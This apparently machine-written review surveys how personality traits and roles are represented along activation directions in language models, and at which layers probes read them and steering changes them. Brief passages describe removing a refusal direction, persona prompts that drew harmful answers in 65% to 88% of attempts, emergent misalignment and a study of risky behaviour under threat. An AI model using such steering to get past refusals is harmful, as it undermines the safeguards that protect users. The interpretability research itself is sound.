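# Layer depth and dimensionality of persona representations in small and large language models

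## Trait directions, layers and hidden size

Persona representations are the patterns of internal activity in a large language model that go with the character it displays, which might be warm, blunt or flattering, or a specific role such as a pirate. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and in doing so learns how many kinds of people write. Its developers then train it to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant, but a prompt or a long conversation can still bring out others. Researchers have found that many character traits correspond to directions in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while it processes text. They can measure how far an activation lies along such a direction, and they can change the model's answers by pushing the activation along it.

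Most of this work uses open-weight models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. Models across that range differ in their number of layers and in their hidden size, which is how many values they pass from one layer to the next. A direction found in a small model may therefore appear at a different layer in a large one, or take a different form.

### The residual stream and the shape of a model

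A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it carries one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, gives the update in a form that simplifies to

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the embedding, a vector the model looks up for the token. The layer's attention adds $a_\ell$, which carries information from other tokens, and its MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, adds $m_\ell$. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a vector that enters at layer 10 can still be there at the last layer, where the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

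The number of coordinates in the stream is the hidden size $d$, also called the model's width. If the model has $L$ layers, the relative depth of layer $\ell$ is $\ell/L$, so layer 14 of 28 and layer 40 of 80 both lie at 0.5. Five models that recur in research on traits have these shapes:

| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Layer at relative depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 14 |
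| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | 23 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 40 |

The layer count of Qwen2.5-7B comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and its hidden size from *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing that lists the model's configuration. Both Llama rows come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the Gemma row from the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). The layer count of 64 for Qwen 3 32B is well established, since Hugging Face's *Qwen3 32B FP4* model card gives the same number as the researchers who have steered the model. The model's hidden size of 5,120 is a little less certain. It comes from ApX, a model catalogue that lists the wrong layer count (60), but the older Qwen2.5-32B, which also has 64 layers, has the same hidden size.

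Depth and width rise together in this table, which makes it hard to separate their effects. From the top row to the bottom, the number of layers grows by a factor of 2.9 and the hidden size by a factor of 2.3. Parameter count does not reliably predict either one. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28, and Gemma 2 9B has the same hidden size as Qwen2.5-7B but 42 layers. These choices partly reflect the designers' preferences. The Gemma Team compared a deep and a wide 9B model with equal parameter counts, found the deep one slightly better (52.0 against 50.8, averaged over four benchmarks), and chose it.

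Papers number layers differently. Some start at 0 and others at 1, and *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 29 layers for Qwen2-7B and 33 for OLMo-7B, presumably because it counts the embedding as a layer. An error of one layer shifts relative depth by 3.6 percentage points in a 28-layer model but by only 1.25 in an 80-layer model.

### Extracting a trait direction

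The usual way to find a trait direction is to make a model show the trait and then its opposite, and compare the activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 240 traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They credit it to Chen and colleagues (2025), who call the resulting directions persona vectors.

1. A strong language model receives the name of a trait and a short description. It writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair demands the trait, and the other tells the model to avoid it and do the opposite. For "impolite", one instruction asks for harsh answers with no softening and its partner for polite and respectful ones.
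2. The model under study answers a set of questions under each prompt. The questions must leave room for the trait without asking for it. One of them is how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer quite differently.
3. Another language model, acting as judge, scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or marks it as a refusal.
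4. The researchers keep a trait only if at least ten pairs differ by 50 points or more.
5. They average the residual stream over the response tokens, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract one average from the other.

Two details in Lu and colleagues' description are unclear. They report 2,400 responses for "each of the positive- and negatively-elicited traits", which most likely means 1,200 per side, since each side has 240 questions and five prompts. They also describe the ten pairs in step 4 as pairs of system prompts, but each trait has only five of those, so they presumably mean pairs of responses. Either way, the filter was lenient. It appears to have removed at most one trait from any model, since the later analysis has 240 components for Qwen and Llama and 239 for Gemma.

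Written out, with $D^+$ for the responses under trait prompts, $D^-$ for those under opposite prompts, and $\bar h_\ell(x,y)$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ averaged over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the trait direction is a difference of means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^+}\bar h_\ell(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^-}\bar h_\ell(x,y)$$

The subtraction gives one vector per layer, each with $d$ coordinates. Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so the topic's contribution largely cancels, and using five wordings of the prompt reduces the effect of any single wording's quirks. Any other difference that reliably separates the two sets remains. If warm answers are also longer and use more exclamation marks, the "warmth" direction will include some length and punctuation.

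Studies also differ in which tokens they use to compute a trait vector. Lu and colleagues average over the whole response, whereas *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses only the last token of the prompt. A vector from the response is partly shaped by the words the model chose, while one from the last prompt token reflects the model's state just before it answers. Two studies that disagree about the best layer for a trait may therefore have measured different things.

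### Measuring, steering and removing

The operations on a trait direction are simple vector arithmetic. They need the direction at unit length, $\hat v_\ell = v_\ell/\lVert v_\ell\rVert$. Monitoring computes a projection, the component of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$p_\ell = \langle \bar h_\ell, \hat v_\ell\rangle$$

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs:

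$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,\hat v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the trait and a negative one away from it. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering towards several values at once, points out that steering takes far less compute than further training because it leaves the weights unchanged. With a unit vector, $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the push, but the same $\alpha$ can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another, because the typical length of $h_\ell$ differs between layers and between models. Lu and colleagues therefore scale their steering vectors by the average length of the residual stream at each layer, which they measure on a large set of real chats. Without such scaling, differences between layers partly reflect differences in the length of $h_\ell$.

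*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates two ways that a vector added to the residual stream affects the output. Part of the vector passes unchanged to the output, whichever layer it is added at. The rest of the effect comes from later layers processing the altered stream, so it requires layers after the edit.

Removing a direction subtracts the activation's own component along it:

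$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - \langle h_\ell, \hat v_\ell\rangle\,\hat v_\ell$$

The projection is then exactly zero, and everything perpendicular to the direction stays as it was. Lu and colleagues use a milder relative of this, which they call activation capping:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - \hat v_\ell\cdot\min(\langle h_\ell, \hat v_\ell\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

The edit sets the projection to a floor $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Removal is the same edit with $\tau = 0$, applied whatever the projection's value.

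A toy model with a hidden size of 2 shows the difference. Suppose warm answers average $(3,1)$ and cold answers average $(1,1)$. The direction from cold to warm is $(2,0)$, or $(1,0)$ at unit length. An activation of $(0.5,4)$ has a projection of 0.5. Steering with $\alpha=2$ moves it to $(2.5,4)$, capping with $\tau=1$ moves it to $(1,4)$, and removal moves it to $(0,4)$. Removal does not make the toy model neutral, because the midpoint between warm and cold is 2, and a projection of 0 is colder than the average cold answer. Zero may not be neutral in a real model either, so a raw projection is hard to interpret without knowing the usual range. Lu and colleagues set their floor at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 responses, which is about where the ordinary assistant's average response falls.

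Researchers used activation arithmetic to steer models before they applied it to character. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered with the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, then averaged such differences over many prompts. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed a direction to change when models refuse requests.

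### Traits, roles and personas

A trait is a quality that a character can have more or less of, such as calm or sarcasm. It has an opposite, so its vector is a difference in activations. A role is a named character, such as a bard, a consultant or a swarm. It has no obvious opposite, so its vector is the mean activation while the model plays the part. Lu and colleagues built role vectors from 275 roles, using five system prompts and 240 questions for each, and a judge sorted the answers by how completely the model had taken on the role. Answers in which the model said it was an AI and then talked a bit like a robot were averaged separately from those in which it claimed to be the robot, so one role could yield two vectors.

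A role vector is a plain mean, so it contains much that all roles share, such as the fact that the model is writing English answers to questions. Lu and colleagues subtract the average over all roles before they compare role vectors. A trait vector has already lost most of that shared part, so a result about one kind of vector does not necessarily hold for the other.

A persona is the whole character that the model presents at a given moment, including its many traits and perhaps a role. The default persona is the helpful assistant. Geometrically, a persona can be treated as a location, a role vector as the average location for one named character, and a trait direction as a line along which locations can differ. Position along a single line does not fully describe a persona. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the assistant's mean activation and the mean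 of the fully played roles. They found that *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the assistant along this axis, although the demon prompts led to more harmful answers.

### Reading a trait and causing it

A projection or a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can show that a trait is readable at some layer, but not that the model uses that information. Lu and colleagues asked the model to play a role in the first turn, measured where its activations then fell on the Assistant Axis, and asked it a harmful question in the second turn. The correlation between the projection after the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52. This makes the projection a useful warning signal, but the role prompt stays in the conversation and might cause the harmful answers independently of the axis.

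A causal test changes the activation while holding the prompt fixed. Lu and colleagues ran this test on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt designed to draw out a compliant persona. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate significantly, often by turning the answer towards a harmless version of the request, and steering the other way raised it slightly. The axis thus passes both tests, though the causal effect was weaker in one direction and text quality fell at high steering strength. Strong enough steering in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a change in behaviour is evidence for a trait only if the text remains coherent and shows that trait in particular.

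If adding a direction brings out a trait, the direction is sufficient to produce it, at least at that layer and strength. If the trait remains after the direction is removed, the model has another way to produce it. A failed attempt at steering may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong layer.

Suppose a trait responds best at layer 14 of a 28-layer model. In an 80-layer model, the matching layer might be 14 if the early layers do the same job in every model, 40 if the computation scales with the model's depth, or 66 if the number of layers left before the output matters most. The best layer for reading a trait may also differ from the best layer for changing it. Lu and colleagues did most of their analysis at the middle layer but found capping most effective at middle to late depths.

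Two random directions in a residual stream with $d$ coordinates typically have a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) of about $1/\sqrt d$ in absolute value, which is 0.017 at 3,584 coordinates and 0.011 at 8,192. A wider model therefore has room for more directions that barely interfere with one another. It could split one trait over several directions, in which case a single difference of means would capture only their average. It could also keep different traits further apart, although traits can share directions even in large models. In the three large models that Lu and colleagues studied, between 4 and 19 dimensions account for 70% of the variation among several hundred role vectors.

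## At which layers a trait can be read

To find where a trait is readable, researchers feed a model labelled texts, record the residual stream at every layer, run the same test on each layer, and plot the scores against depth. The test is commonly either a probe or a measure of class separation, and the two can give very different curves for the same activations.

A linear probe is a classifier fitted separately at each layer:

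$$p_\ell(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell\, h_\ell(x)+b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the stream at a chosen token of text $x$, and $y$ is a label such as "extraversion". Training adjusts only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the language model. The researcher then scores the probe on texts not used in training.

Separation measures need no training. The silhouette score compares $a$, a point's average distance to the other points of its own class, with $b$, its average distance to the points of the nearest other class:

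$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated classes and close to 0 for overlapping ones. A simpler measure is the distance between the two class averages, or centroids. That distance grows whenever all the residual stream vectors get longer, whereas the silhouette score depends only on ratios of distances.

Suppose warm and cold answers differ by exactly 1 on one coordinate, while differences in topic spread the answers by 10 or more on hundreds of others. A probe can classify every answer correctly using only the first coordinate, but the silhouette score would be near 0 because topic accounts for almost all of the distance between any two answers. A probe can therefore detect a trait as soon as it is present along some direction, but a separation measure is high only once the trait is one of the main ways the activations differ.

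### Statements for and against a persona

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B. They took fourteen personas from an existing collection of model-written statements: the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, extraversion and neuroticism), five ethical views and four political views. Each persona had 300 statements that fit it and 300 that did not. For extraversion, a statement that fits expresses enjoyment of social events, and one that does not expresses a preference for time alone. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each statement, projected these activations onto their leading principal components, and measured how far apart the two groups lay.

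The largest centroid distances were in layers 20 to 31, roughly the final third of the layers. In Llama 3, from layer 1 to layer 31, the silhouette score for agreeableness rose from 0.50 to 0.79 and the centroid distance from 0.40 to 27.57.

The result is weaker for Mistral. Its centroid distances also grew (from 0.11 to 5.40 for agreeableness), but its silhouette scores were lower at layer 31 than at layer 1 for all fourteen personas, so the spread within each group must have grown faster than the gap between the groups. Some distances in the other two models are also odd. In Granite's last layer, nine personas have centroid distances between 16 and 19, and the other five between about 2,000 and 28,000, which suggests a few extreme activations. In Llama 3, all fourteen distances lie between 26.8 and 28.2. Such different personas are unlikely to be equally far from their opposites, so the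 distance may partly reflect something that the fitting statements share regardless of persona.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of risky behaviour under threat, also uses centroid distances. It projects the responses of three 8B models onto persona vectors and finds the groups furthest apart at layer 20. Its table covers only five layers, from 4 to 20, so it doesn't show whether a later layer would separate the groups better.

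Cintas and colleagues also asked which of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3's last layer mark each persona. Their method, Deep Scan, learns the normal range of each coordinate from one set of statements, then searches for the group of coordinates and test statements that deviates most from those ranges. At layer 31, the coordinates it chose identified agreeable statements with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.998, compared with 0.51 and 0.25 at layer 1.

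| Kind of persona | Coordinates shared by all personas of that kind | Coordinates unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (5) | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 |
| Politics (4) | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 |
| Personality (5) | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 |

The ethical views overlap most, and the political ones have the most coordinates of their own. The method separated a persona from its opposite far better than from other personas of the same kind, where precision for most personas fell to between 0.42 and 0.63. The overlap percentages do not measure how similar two trait directions are, because two directions can use the same coordinates and still be perpendicular, as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are.

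### Traits named in the prompt

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, trained probes on eleven models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to answer with one of three personalities (neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness) and to give its opinion on a topic. One passage describes the probe as reading the final output token, but the figure caption and the appendix both specify the last input token, just before the answer begins.

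They scored each layer by V-information, which is how much the probe's uncertainty about the label falls when it sees the activation instead of a blank vector:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R_\ell\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R_\ell)$$

With three equally common labels, a probe that sees nothing has an uncertainty of $\ln 3\approx1.0986$, which is therefore the most it can gain. The paper writes its formula with base-2 logarithms, for which the ceiling would be 1.585, but the published scores flatten out at 1.0986, so they are almost certainly in natural units. As percentages of that ceiling, the averages over blocks of four layers are:

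| Layers | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 38 | 37 | 52 | 46 |
| 4 to 7 | 80 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
| 8 to 11 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
| 12 to 15 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| 16 to 19 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| 20 to 23 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| 24 to 27 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| 28 to 31 | 100 | 99 | – | – |

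Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers, but the results suggest that a trait can be read somewhat earlier. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 80% of the available information by layers 4 to 7 and 95% by layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way up. The score can hardly rise after that, so the plateau doesn't show which upper layer represents the trait best.

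Instruction-tuned models mostly score 1 to 3% higher than their base versions in the middle and upper layers, and slightly lower in layers 4 to 7. The paper interprets this as a sign that instruction tuning sharpens the encoding of personality. The gap is much wider in Qwen2.5-7B, where the base model trails by about 15 points of the ceiling in layers 12 to 15 and then mostly catches up. In InternLM 7B, the base model is ahead in the last two blocks. At least in Qwen, instruction tuning may therefore affect how early a trait becomes readable more than whether it becomes readable.

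Because the prompt in this experiment names the trait, a probe can succeed by detecting a trace of the word "extraversion" that attention has carried to the last token, whether or not the model is about to write like an extravert. Probes do nearly as well on base models, which fits this simpler explanation.

### Where opposed traits form clusters

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted high-trait and low-trait samples for each of the Big Five along the main principal components at every layer. They found clearly separate clusters from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B (a relative depth of about 0.38) and from layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B (about 0.5), counting from 0. The separation grew in deeper layers. They judged where it began by eye, without a numerical threshold.

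The researchers measured activations inside each layer's MLP, usually called neurons, rather than the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944. For each neuron they computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between its high-trait and low-trait averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. At layer 12 of Llama 3, an average of 29% of neurons exceeded 0.8, ranging from 21% for agreeableness to 41% for openness. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 40%.

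The trait is unlikely to have first appeared at that layer, because so many neurons have large effects. The clusters probably mark where the trait became a main source of variation, and a probe could have read it at an earlier layer.

### Recognising a trait in a questionnaire

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) prompted models to name the trait described by each of the 60 items in the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire. They then trained linear probes to predict the trait from the residual stream at the final token. Because there were only 60 items, they trained each probe on 59 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every item. Chance accuracy was about 20%.

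The study covers seven instruction-tuned models. Its main model is Llama 3 8B. It uses Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B to check whether the pattern holds elsewhere, and Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5-3B to compare sizes. In all seven, probe accuracy rose sharply in the early layers, reached a high level by a relative depth of about 0.2 (about layer 6 in Llama 3 8B), and stayed there to the end. Smaller and larger models from the same family had very similar curves. Harada and Hamada plot the accuracies without giving numbers, so these findings describe only the shape of the curves.

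The pattern across layers was less uniform for individual neurons. For each trait, the researchers selected the 1,000 neurons whose activations best ranked that trait's items above the others. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons clustered in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Neurons selective for agreeableness were already plentiful in the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality (the questionnaire's name for neuroticism) and open-mindedness became common only later. The sets for different traits overlapped far less than expected by chance, although extraversion shared more neurons with the others. Editing the selected neurons at layer 16 alone changed the probe's prediction but almost never the model's output label, so a trait can be readable at a layer where editing has little effect on the output.

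Early accuracy may also come from wording. Questionnaire items about anxiety contain anxious words, and a probe could sort them by vocabulary without detecting neuroticism itself. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied an emotion and its component factors, found unstable accuracy in early layers and near-perfect accuracy in the middle and late ones. Probes trained on early layers did badly on later layers, and the paper suggests they learned cues such as sentence length. That test is not conclusive, because a model could also represent the same concept along a different direction in later layers.

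### Why the reported depths disagree

Two studies of Llama 3 8B reached different results, a relative depth of 0.2 in one and the final third of the layers in the other. Harada and Hamada attribute the difference to the task. Their probe tests whether the model recognises which trait a sentence describes, while the other studies concern how a persona shows up in what the model writes. The model could recognise a trait early and still need later layers to express an instructed personality in its choice of words.

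Other evidence suggests that two properties of the same model can become readable at different depths. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow data. It scores probes by ROC AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes for the models' self-assessments exceeded 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. Probes for harmful behaviour ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 and peaked around layers 32 to 48.

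Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied how adopting a persona changes a model's representations of other concepts. They told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, recorded activations for over 9,000 common words, and placed each word on axes such as good–bad and liberal–conservative. In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 24 of 32, words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words on the conservative side tended to fall on the good side (0.79), and without a persona there was almost no correlation (0.02). A sweep over layers showed that these persona-consistent representations formed after half the model's depth, much later than the point at which a probe can identify which trait a prompt names.

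The task explanation is only part of the answer, because neither Cintas and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues measured a model while it wrote in character. Cintas and colleagues recorded the model reading finished statements, which is closer to recognition than to expression. Ju and colleagues stopped measuring at the end of the prompt. Their scores were already high at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.35, so they hardly conflict with Harada and Hamada's results.

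Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Harada and Hamada compressed their activations to two dimensions and found that silhouette scores were higher in the shallow and middle layers and tended to fall in later ones, even though probes still succeeded there. Cintas and colleagues used different texts and a different compression method on the same model, and found that the silhouette score rose with depth. The layer with the cleanest clusters is therefore not a fixed property of a model. Probe results are more consistent, and by that measure a named or described trait can be read within roughly the first third of the layers.

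Differences between hidden representations also accumulate with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Personality Vector* (2025), which alters personality by merging model weights, finds that the cosine similarity of hidden representations declines steadily with depth, with some larger drops after layer 16. The paper interprets this as deeper layers encoding more trait-specific features, but some decline would occur even if no late layer specialised in personality.

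### What the designs can show about size

Cintas and colleagues tested three models with the same number of layers and the same hidden size. Their result therefore cannot show whether the pattern depends on layer number (from layer 20) or relative depth (the final third), and it gives no evidence about width. The models Ju and colleagues compared are also nearly the same size, so their comparison is informative about instruction tuning rather than scale.

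In Zheng and colleagues' study, clusters separated at an earlier layer in the 32-layer Llama than in the 28-layer Qwen. This fits neither simple rule, because clusters would separate at the same layer in both models if they formed at a fixed layer, and later in Llama if they formed at a fixed relative depth. Two models from different families, with onsets judged by eye, are too few to refute either rule, but they show that differences between families can be as large as the effect of depth that researchers are looking for.

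Harada and Hamada compared sizes within families, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 pair is unusually useful for separating relative depth from absolute position, because the smaller model has more layers. But a relative depth of 0.2 falls at about layer 7 in the 3B model and layer 6 in the 7B model, too close to tell which one the onset follows. With only 60 test items, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so the comparison could also miss a modest effect of size. Harada and Hamada suggest that size matters little here because models learn personality concepts from common vocabulary and evaluative language, which small models also pick up well.

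Evidence from larger models is thinner. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used linear regression on the scores and character descriptions to fit a direction for each trait at each of the model's 80 layers. To test the directions, they projected activations for adjectives associated with high or low levels of each trait onto them. The high and low adjectives separated best in the middle to late layers. This resembles the later results from 8B models, but the study used different texts and probes from the smaller-model studies and tested only the 70B model.

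Kozlowski and colleagues come closest to a real comparison of model sizes, with two models from each of four families: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) and Ministral 3 (8B and 14B). They measured how the similarities among 33 semantic axes changed between the liberal and conservative personas, and compared those changes across models. At 75% of each model's depth, the changes correlated at 0.84 on average over the 28 pairs of models, so models of very different sizes change in much the same way at the same relative depth. The study is less suited to finding exactly where the change begins, because it sampled only every fourth layer, which is 12.5% of the depth in Llama 3.1 8B and 5% in the 70B model. It also covers only two political personas, and no study here runs the same probe for the Big Five on small and large members of one family beyond 8 billion parameters.

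## At which layers steering changes a trait

Probes can detect a named trait in roughly the first third of a model's layers. To find where steering changes the trait, researchers usually run a layer sweep. They extract a trait direction at each layer using the same method, then add each direction to the residual stream at its layer, one layer per run, while the model answers a fixed set of questions. As in extraction, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The prompt doesn't ask for the trait, so a rise in the score must come from the added vector.

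The judge also has to score coherence, because strong steering can garble text in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and chronically helpless ones. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the judge found the text incoherent. Coherence collapsed sooner when they steered towards a trait than away from it.

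### A sweep over the Big Five in Qwen2.5-7B

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report one of the few layer sweeps that cover many traits. They followed the recipe of Chen and colleagues and made two vectors for each Big Five trait, one for each pole, such as *outgoing* and *solitary* for extraversion. They added each vector to Qwen2.5-7B at five layers, always with a coefficient of 1. They did not rescale the vectors, so this shifts the activation by the full difference between the average activations for trait responses and opposite responses at that layer.

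| Trait pole | No steering | Layer 5 (0.18) | Layer 10 (0.36) | Layer 15 (0.54) | Layer 20 (0.71) | Layer 25 (0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 75.3 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 63.9 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 17.5 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 21.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
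| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Average of all ten | 49.4 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 71.4 | 56.7 |

Steering at layer 20 raised the average score by 22 points, about three times as much as steering at layer 15 or layer 25. Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten poles. The other two, *calm* and *dependable*, already scored above 93 without steering and had almost no room to rise. *Self-interested* barely moved at any layer, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

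The average makes the peak look sharper than it is for most traits. *Careless* rises from 15.6 to 84.4 between layers 15 and 20, which accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two averages. The other nine poles average 61.5 at layer 15 and 69.9 at layer 20, so the peak remains but is flatter. Noise is a smaller concern, because the paper reports a second set of scores at the same coefficient, apparently also at layer 20, and the two sets differ by less than 2 points for every pole.

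The spacing of the grid matters more, since the true peak could lie anywhere between layers 15 and 25. Testing only one coefficient is also a limitation, because the judge's scores do not rise evenly with steering strength. In the second set of scores, *nervous* goes from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at coefficient 1 and 96.8 at coefficient 2. A layer that looks weak at coefficient 1 might therefore do well at 2, which the sweep did not test. The sweep also did not score coherence at each layer.

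Even so, steering at layer 5 raised the average by only about 1 point, and at layer 10 by less than 4, although Ju and colleagues could already read a prompted personality well with probes at those depths in the same model. The two experiments define personality differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Giving each layer its own strength

A fairer comparison lets each layer use its own best steering strength. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, did this for layers 8 to 25 of three 32-layer models, trying strengths from 0.25 to 32 and keeping the best result at each layer. To build the vectors for this sweep, they took the questions a model had answered wrongly and subtracted its average activation on the wrong answers it chose from its average activation on the correct ones.

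They tested these vectors on 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about social bias, moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering worked best at around layer 14, a relative depth of 0.44, in nearly all the tasks and models. They recommend steering in the middle third of a model's layers, for example at layer 14 or 16 of 32.

The advice is reasonable for models of that shape, but the data don't support it more broadly. All three models have 32 layers, so the result cannot distinguish "the middle third" from "around layer 14". Two of the three are also versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so their agreement is less surprising. Most of the tasks have little to do with character, and choosing the right option is a much narrower behaviour than writing a whole answer in a certain way.

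Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared models of two different depths. The study covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 32 layers each, and Qwen2.5-7B with 28. It steers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. Each test item offers one answer that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it, and the score is the probability of the matching answer when only these two count:

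$$\pi=\frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+}+e^{z^-}}$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to the two answers. This measure needs no judge model, which removes one source of error, but it covers only a single choice and does not show how steering affects the text the model writes.

Raj first steered at every layer with strengths of +1 and −1 and found the layer where the two runs differed most. Raj then tried eight non-zero strengths from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers centred on that one, and picked the layer where the best increase in the behaviour plus the best decrease was largest. Counting layers from 0, the chosen layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5. The chosen layers come latest in the Qwen model, although it has four fewer layers than the others.

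Raj measured the loss of general ability only after choosing the layers. The chosen layers are therefore those with the strongest effect on behaviour, and a neighbouring layer might change behaviour almost as much with less loss of general ability.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned even smaller models on narrow material, such as documents with false tips about baking cakes. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after this training and averaged the change in activations across the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. Adding one of these average changes to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training documents, even when the prompt was unrelated to them.

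Steering was tested at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. It worked best at the middle layer and worsened towards the end. The difference vector was scaled to the typical length of the residual stream, then multiplied by the largest factor found to keep at least 8 of 10 sampled answers coherent, so the comparison does not depend on one arbitrary strength.

Minder and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they read the same vectors by converting each one into the words it most strongly promotes. These words matched the training topic better towards the last layer. A vector from near the end of the model can therefore show its content clearly and still steer poorly. The content here was a topic, though, and the best layer for a trait in these two models could be different.

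### A good layer with a poor direction

The result of a layer sweep also depends on which direction the researchers add. *The Steerable Self* compares three interventions on the Big Five in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Adding the difference of means raised the judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer, and could either raise or lower a trait. Neither steering along a trained probe's direction nor removing a direction shifted behaviour reliably, although all three methods had the same peak layers. The study found the useful direction in the early to middle layers.

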